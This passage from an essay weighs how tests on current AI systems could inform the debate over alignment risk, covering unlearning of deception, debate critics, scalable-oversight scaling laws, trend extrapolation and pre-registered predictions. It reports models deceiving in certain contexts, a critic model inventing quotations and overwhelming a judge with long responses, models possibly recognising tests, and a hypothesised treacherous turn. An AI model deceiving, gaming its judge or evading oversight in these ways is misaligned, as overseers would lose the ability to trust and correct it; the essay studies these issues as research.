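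Companies' published results can't replace this test because companies change their methods with every release. If a fault stays rare through five versions, the original correction may have lasted, or staff may have replaced it four times. Users benefit either way, but only the first case would show that a correction carries over to more capable systems. The second depends on someone noticing the fault before each replacement.

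The clean-looking result might also be false, because a successor may recognise the test, or the correction may have replaced the fault with one that the test doesn't measure. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives an example of a hidden side effect within a single model. The researchers collected questions that the model answered honestly in a neutral context and falsely in a context that encouraged deception, although its underlying belief was the same. They then trained it to answer in the deceptive context as it had in the neutral one. This removed almost all of the deception, but the model began to ignore the context entirely. Neither its deception rate nor standard tests of ability revealed this. Methods that preserved its attention to context removed less of the deception.

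Kenton and colleagues tested how well a correction held up when they weakened the judge and kept the model the same. They had a second copy of the model criticise each answer, and rewarded that copy when the judge rejected the answer. With this critic, accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without it, and did not collapse afterwards. When the researchers weakened the judge, the correction held up less well, and the critic began inventing quotations and errors. Letting the first copy reply to the critic made up for most of the loss.

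The correction kept working only because the researchers strengthened it, and they could tell when to do so because they knew the right answers. In earlier trials without a word limit, the critic had quickly learned to overwhelm the judge with long responses. Skeptics can say this is normal engineering, but advocates can reply that researchers might not have noticed the problem if the task had been to write a research plan, which has no known right answer to check against.

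### How far a trend can reach

None of the five tests shows how a system behaves once it can resist correction, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares care about most. In every test, people can switch the model off afterwards. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from a trend across weaker systems, and the value of that evidence depends on how far they extrapolate.

Suppose raters accept 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 24% of the second's. One forecaster thinks the figure rises by 4 points with each model, and another thinks it grows by a fifth each time. For the third model, they predict 28% and 28.8%. A check of 1,000 wrong answers would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, too large to distinguish forecasts 0.8 points apart. By the eighth model, the forecasts are 48% and 72%. Both forecasts fit the original data equally well, and neither allows for raters getting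 better tools.

A flat trend can also be temporary. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models the supervision of a strong AI by a weaker one as a game between unequal players. In this model, a player's skill at the game rises with general ability only in a middle range. Below that range the player is too weak to play properly, and above it further ability brings no improvement. Someone who measured only weak systems would see a flat trend and might conclude that general ability doesn't matter.

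Engels also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would win about ten games in eleven, the estimated chance of success was 52% in a debate game but only about 10% in a game of finding a hidden flaw in a program. The chance fell further for stronger systems. Extrapolating from these games to real supervision therefore depends more on which game it resembles than on how precisely the results are measured.

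Even a short extrapolation can fail to confirm an earlier result. Wang looked for a measurement that could predict, before training, how badly a judge would be fooled. The best candidate had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome in the eight pairings used to choose it, against 0.76 for a simple measure of the judge's accuracy. When Wang tested it on three new judges, the results were inconclusive and did not favour it over the simple measure.

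Researchers can find out how far ahead to trust a trend by fitting it to older models, using it to predict newer ones, and measuring how quickly the errors grow. If forecasts are good one generation ahead but useless three ahead, researchers should not rely on them ten ahead. This test would work reasonably well for the incentive claim, since raters and rewards would operate much as they do now for the next few generations.

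Extrapolating the trend would work badly for a treacherous turn, where the prediction is that the AI's behaviour changes when its situation does. Kenton and colleagues make the related point that the judge and the trained model in their experiment were similar systems, whereas people overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. They add that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the experiment more realistic. The trend could then be followed further, but only while people can still check the first judge in the sequence.

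### Recording predictions in advance

Advocates and skeptics could make these tests more informative by agreeing on a threshold and a rule for deciding the outcome, and each writing down a probability, before anyone runs them. For the test with fixed raters, they might forecast the result of a study completed by the end of 2028, in which a team independent of AI companies tests at least three models of increasing ability on at least 100 raters. The prediction would come true if the rate at which raters accept wrong answers is at least 10 percentage points higher for the most capable model than for the least capable, counting only questions that both got wrong. A named third party would rank the models' ability by a published benchmark and settle disputes. If nobody runs the study, the forecasts would not be scored. Metaculus's conditional pairs already provide a format for such forecasts,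 and a proper scoring rule would reward both sides for reporting the probabilities they believe.

Some researchers have begun to record their plans in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their four main experiments beforehand, but not the follow-up survey that found the effects fading. Wang wrote a specification for each stage of the work and computed a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. A forecaster who publishes the hash of a prediction can keep the prediction private and later prove that it hasn't changed.

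One of the rules Wang fixed in advance led to the finding that the size of the trained model mattered only under the strongest judge. The finding disappeared at a lower threshold, which Wang had also registered, because the original threshold happened to lie just above the level at which that judge's errors stopped rising. Wang rejected the finding and explained why. In another stage, the outcome matched neither direction Wang had specified. Advocates and skeptics would do well to register several thresholds and to say beforehand what they would conclude from a result that neither side expects.

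Leading advocates and skeptics do not seem to have publicly given rival probabilities for tests like these. An exchange in 2023 came fairly close. Barnett asked Soares to name something people can do that language models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares replied that if developers trained the coming models only on text from before 1990 and asked them what a superintelligent machine should do, he didn't expect them to come up with the idea of pointing it towards what people would want on reflection. This prediction has a clear condition and a recognisable outcome, but Soares gave no probability or date, and nobody was assigned to judge whether an answer was close enough. He also said that it tested the relevant ability only tangentially. Testing it would require someone to train a large model on old text.

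Trying to agree on terms could be useful even if nobody ran the tests. An advocate and a skeptic might find that they assign nearly the same probabilities to all five results. Their disagreement would then be entirely about systems that can resist correction, and they could stop arguing about what today's chatbots prove.
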